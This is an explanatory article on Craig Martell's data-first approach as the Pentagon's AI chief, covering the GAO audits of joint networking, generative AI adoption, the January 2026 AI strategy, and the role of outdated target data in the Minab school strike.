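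This is good evidence that Martell's approach could change how officials worked, at least when the deputy secretary backed it with a deadline. It is weaker evidence about data quality, because a metric could count toward the 105 even if its data were wrong, and Martell did not report how many metrics had met the standard before July. User numbers do not measure accuracy either, as the 2022 audits of Ukraine money showed.

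The CDAO gathered its AI development tools, which belonged at the top of the hierarchy, under the name Alpha-1. They included five companies' platforms for managing AI projects, as well as simulators and testing software for autonomous vehicles. The office was also piloting the labeling service that Martell had planned, starting with image recognition. It planned to let companies in Replicator, the department's effort to field large numbers of drones, test their software on government data.

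The Smart Sensor project shows why AI developers have to keep going back to their data. It put software on an MQ-9 Reaper drone to detect objects during flight, so the drone could send back important findings instead of all its video. The team had first prepared the system for missions over land and had to retrain it quickly to work over the sea for a deployment with Indo-Pacific Command in fiscal 2023. Martell called the deployment extremely useful but acknowledged that some objectives needed more work. The Marine Corps planned to start using the system in late 2025.

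### Failed networks and the Joint Fires Network

At the March 2023 hearing, Gallagher doubted that JADC2 would do better than two earlier attempts to connect the department's systems, the Global Information Grid and the Joint Information Environment, and asked whether Martell had studied why they failed. Martell replied that he had "tried very hard to ignore history", because reading about the old projects was drawing him into the old ways of thinking. He did say that their planners had fixed rigid requirements long before delivery, and that the world had changed by then.

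That criticism is reasonable, and so was responding to it with GIDE's short cycles. But besides rigid requirements, GAO's audits describe services that put their own systems ahead of joint ones, and faster software development does not change that preference. Martell might have paid more attention to who could make the services cooperate if he had studied the earlier networks more.

In March 2024, Representative Morgan Luttrell asked what would happen if the CDAO could direct the services' work on CJADC2. Martell said he was "not a fan" of the idea because centrally imposed solutions would fit nobody well. He did want authority over the interfaces through which data enter and leave the services' systems. In a later written answer, he cited Hicks's February 2022 memorandum as the source of his authority to build the data integration layer. That authority let him offer the layer to the services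 but did not require them to pay for a working connection to it.

The Joint Fires Network gives commanders a shared picture of targets and tools for planning attacks on them across services. The Pentagon's research and engineering office led the prototype with Indo-Pacific Command, and by 2025 the network was becoming an official program. Gallagher said that the command had "pieced together" the network because it had no JADC2 system to use. Martell answered that his office supplied much of the data layer beneath it, though some of that layer was already the command's own, and that a CDAO team worked with the command to find more data. The layer included the Joint Operating System, for which the company Anduril had placed hardware around the Pacific to move data quickly.

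Gallagher and Martell were probably both right. The network began because of the command's urgent need, and data work from Martell's office made it more useful. Martell attributed the "success and some failures" of the latest GIDE event in the Pacific to the partnership, but left the details for the closed session.

The open marketplace of applications did not exist yet either. Martell said the CDAO had worked mostly with Anduril and Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System. He expected to write requirements within three to six months so that other companies could join. A year later, officials from several organizations told GAO they worried about becoming dependent on one contractor's AI software, which the CDAO was using in its experiments.

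### What the auditors found

GAO published its first audit in January 2023, two weeks before GIDE V. It found that the department had not decided which existing systems would be part of JADC2 and had no overall estimate of cost or schedule. The Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million to its own contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, without delivering any new capability. Officials from four working groups said the team coordinating JADC2 could not make the services follow its recommendations, although the team's chair said disputes could go to a group led by the deputy secretary. The department responded only with technical comments. Most of this happened before Martell could have affected it, so the audit is better evidence of the situation he inherited than of his performance.

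The April 2025 audit covers his tenure more fully. The auditors interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands, and several could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. GAO found that the department still had no framework to guide spending or track progress. It also found that organizations did not widely share lessons from their experiments, which meant that a team could spend months on a problem another had already solved.

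This fits poorly with Martell's own assessment. When Gallagher asked him in March 2024 how to judge his tenure, he cited a "massive increase in demand for getting it right" and said that his office, at least, no longer had any doubt about what CJADC2 was. The year before, he had proposed measuring how quickly people could use a new tool and how many decisions each command based on data. He gave no results for either measure. Gallagher also asked about reports of poor staff surveys at the CDAO. Martell said that merging four organizations was bound to upset people, but took responsibility for initially putting execution ahead of communication.

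GAO recommended that the department create a framework, share lessons and address the main obstacles. The department agreed with the last two recommendations and partly agreed with the first, saying that a process it was already developing to manage related investments would meet it. GAO agreed that the process could largely do so if it included clear guidance and a way to track progress. GAO's page for the audit lists all three recommendations as open.

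Some of the obstacles have little to do with data quality. American officials told the auditors about a secret database that was critical to cooperation with Australia and the United Kingdom but closed to foreigners. Even if the United States has agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, it cannot put them on the same network until those two countries also have an agreement with each other. The DoD Office of Inspector General separately audited the department's work on sharing information with such partners in *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025).

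The CDAO also scaled back its plans for the layer after Martell left. In 2023 it had set out to build a system that would connect the department's data sources. Under new leadership, officials described the layer as a computing environment that links data where they already are, and told GAO that the department would not have a single repository or integration layer. Martell had already described a layer made of many vendors' products, so this was partly a change of emphasis, but it left organizations to do more of the work of connecting the systems they owned.

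## Generative AI and the Pentagon after Martell, 2023 to 2026

Most of Martell's examples involved models built for one task, such as finding tanks in images. In November 2022, less than six months after he took office, OpenAI released ChatGPT and made large language models famous. These models learn general skills from an enormous amount of text, so they can summarize a report, answer questions or write code without the customer first training them on labeled examples. Officials who had wanted AI to work like magic now had something that seemed much closer to that.

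In August 2023 Hicks set up Task Force Lima to find military uses for generative AI and reduce its risks. Martell told Congress the following March that the task force had consulted the services, the combatant commands and the intelligence agencies. His office was also developing a "maturity model" to help the department judge whether a language model suited a particular use, and in February 2024 it was still asking companies for advice on this.

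At the March hearing, Martell said that military use of these models would require a lot of work to standardize the data going in and validate what came out, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon's outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024). He noted that the models still hallucinated, or stated false things as fact, and that some research suggested they always would. But he put more weight on the effort of catching the mistakes, saying that "it takes a very high cognitive load to validate the output" and that he was "very uncomfortable" with answers that were hard to validate.

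Suppose an officer asks a model to summarize 200 pages of repair reports. If the only way to check the summary is to read all 200 pages, the model has saved no time. If each of its 20 claims comes with a page reference, the officer can check them in perhaps half an hour. Checking the references catches false claims, but it doesn't reveal important facts that the model left out or that were never in the reports.

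### Pretrained models and messy data

Language models weaken part of Martell's argument. He had put labeled data near the bottom of the hierarchy partly because a contractor needs labels to train a model. Language models come pretrained, so their users can often skip that step. He also told the hearing that data would arrive in "a thousand different formats", and that troops in the field would spend all their time turning PDFs and Word documents into structured data. Language models are good at this work. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude scans and summarizes documents for Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software.

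So a unit no longer has to perfect its data before it gets anything useful from AI. It can even use the AI to improve the data. But how much this helps depends on what is wrong with them, as the invented tank records show:

- One database uses its own date format. A model can convert the dates easily.
- Ten tanks appear twice under slightly different names. A model can suggest likely matches, and staff can confirm them by serial number.
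- A tank is "ready" in one list and "in repair" in the other. A model can spot the contradiction, but it can't tell from the two lists which is right.
- A tank broke down this morning and nobody recorded it. A model can't find the breakdown in any document, because it isn't there.

Language models are most useful for errors that leave some trace in the records. They can't supply a fact that nobody has recorded or use a record they have no permission to open. A pretrained model contains a great deal of general information about tanks, but not where a particular battalion's tanks were on a given morning. Developers usually supply such details by having software search the organization's records and pass the relevant ones to the model. If the search covers only one of two databases, the model may give a fluent answer based on the wrong one.

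Labels also remain useful for testing, though the user may need far fewer of them. Suppose a model reads 10,000 repair reports and decides whether each tank is ready. If inspectors check a random 400 of its answers and find eight mistakes, or 2%, the error rate for all 10,000 is probably between 1% and 4%. That is good enough for estimating how many spare parts to buy, but not for deciding which building to bomb, because one can't tell from an average whether the record for that building is correct.

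The strict reading of the hierarchy, in which data work has to finish first, fits this period poorly. Martell's looser version fits much better, because people still need current, correct records and some way to check the answers, even with a more capable model.

### Martell's successors and his later employers

Sources give Martell's last day as either March 31 or April 15, 2024. The earlier date fits better with his successor, Radha Plumb, starting on April 9. Plumb left in January 2025, and Douglas Matty held the post from April to December of that year. Cameron Stanley took over on January 12, 2026, as the fourth permanent chief in less than four years. This turnover probably hurt the slower parts of Martell's program. Fixing old systems as their contracts come up for renewal takes years, and each new chief has reasons to prefer something quicker.

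GIDE had reached its eleventh event by July 2024, and the department planned another for March and April 2025 alongside Project Convergence, an Army-led series of experiments. Maven grew much faster after its limited rollout in fiscal 2023. Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said that by the start of the war in February 2026, the Pentagon was relying on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

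Martell became chief technology officer of Cohesity, a data security and management company, in 2024, and its chief AI officer after it merged with Veritas that December. By June 2025 he was chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin. Both jobs matter when weighing what he has said about data since leaving government, because Cohesity makes money when customers worry about their data, and Lockheed Martin was the company in Representative Matt Gaetz's question about contractors claiming to own the data from their weapons.

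### The January 2026 AI strategy

The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War. On January 9, 2026, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as a "wartime-speed" agenda. In the AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force through seven projects, including software agents for planning battles, AI-driven simulations, and GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at all classification levels. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention a plan to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on both classified and unclassified networks.

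Hegseth kept some of Martell's needs and left others out:

| What Martell said AI needed | What the 2026 strategy orders |
|---|---|
| Data that people can find | Each organization must send the CDAO its catalog of data and interfaces within 30 days |
| Data that people can access | The CDAO can order the release of any data to cleared users with a valid purpose |
| Correct, current data with a named owner | No specific order |
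| Labeled data | No specific order |
| Metrics | The CDAO must measure speed of deployment, use of AI systems and effect on missions |
| Skilled people | Organizations must use special hiring and pay powers, and write talent plans within 60 days |

The strategy gives the CDAO more authority over data access than it had under Martell. The office could already see the department's data, and Hegseth also let it order other organizations to release data to third parties. An organization that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can overrule it or take the matter to the deputy secretary. This process addresses a problem Martell's office had with the services, which could agree with him in principle and then do very little.

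The order on catalogs is less impressive because it enforces a memorandum from May 2021. The department had to repeat the instruction almost five years later, so many organizations had probably not followed it properly. Program managers must also make their systems' interfaces open enough for another company to connect without the original contractor's help. Martell wanted much the same when he proposed separate markets for data and applications.

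But data can be listed in a catalog and still be wrong. Of VAULTIS, the department's seven goals for its data, Hegseth's orders mostly cover making data visible, accessible and interoperable. They contain little about making it trustworthy. The strategy lists "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations among America's main advantages, but does not address how much of that data is still correct.

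Speed gets far more attention. The department wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define "alignment", which in AI usually means getting a system to do what people intend. The CDAO must rank projects by speed and impact, and the rankings will largely decide which get more money. A manager who spends six months correcting old records will look slow, and may have no impact to show until another team uses the records.

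Hegseth also lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must "eliminate blockers". This could mean removing obstacles that delay testing, or treating testing itself as an obstacle. The second reading would be the more serious break with Martell, who wished his office had done more to monitor models after delivery. A new monthly board can waive any requirement not set by law, so the effect on testing depends largely on how its members read the phrase.

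If anything, replacing models every month strengthens Martell's case for government-owned labels. An office that keeps a good set of test questions with known answers can check within hours whether each new model is worse at something the troops depend on. The strategy requires benchmarks for "model objectivity", meaning mainly freedom from ideological bias, but not for accuracy on military tasks. The CDAO could define the required measures of mission impact to include accuracy.

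The CDAO still published guidance on data quality in August 2026. The guidance includes questions about whether organizations have labeled or representative data, whether gaps in the data could affect the AI's results, and how they regularly check accuracy. It also links to advice on naming authoritative data sets and on the duties of data stewards. Martell would have asked similar questions, but organizations can treat the guidance as advice, while the orders on access and speed come with deadlines.

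### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death tolls are higher. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had still not released its own findings in late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), so the account below relies mostly on unnamed officials.

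The accounts agree that the target data were out of date. On March 11 the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, possibly because of the outdated data. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an American official and another person familiar with the targeting said the early findings pointed to the American military. Just Security describes the core finding as an error caused by the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the target.

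The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes the most detailed account of how this happened, from the Los Angeles Times. The military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

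This case closely matches the failure Martell warned of. Someone in the department had noticed that the site was changing, but the people choosing targets could not see that person's note. A data integration layer connecting the two systems could have helped, but only if someone had set it up to show the note beside the target and an analyst had followed it up.

Missing connections are only part of the explanation. CNN's three sources said senior commanders had disregarded notices in the database that intelligence on some Iranian targets was very old, according to *CNN* (2026), a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Officials had also exchanged messages about reviewing those targets again. If this is right, the database had correctly flagged the old intelligence, and better data management would not have been enough. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven,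 told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that even in 2017 he could hardly find people for it. That supports the first version of Martell's hierarchy, which put talent, culture and leadership underneath the data.

AI's role is less certain. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that the military compiled over decades, and that Maven's AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg in October that Maven had recommended the site for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Both accounts can be true, because analysts could have put the building on the list years earlier and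 the software could then have recommended it from that list. The software did not order or carry out the strike in either account.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The objection about messy data is most persuasive here, because a model using untidy public sources might have caught what a formal database missed. But someone would have to give the model those sources and ask it to check them. A model given only the official entry will still identify the building as a naval facility.

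The pace of the strikes made targets harder to check. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Rechecking each of the first 1,000 for an hour would have taken 125 analysts one eight-hour shift. That many skilled people would be hard to find at once, but the number isn't absurd for a war the military had time to prepare for. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterward matters most. Without those checks, he said, a military can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse, which is the same argument Martell made for metrics.

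Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process. These changes use AI to find bad data, a role Martell did not include in his hierarchy. However, Maven still cannot correct the official databases. A flag may stop one strike, but any other program that reads the database will get the same wrong label until somebody fixes the entry.
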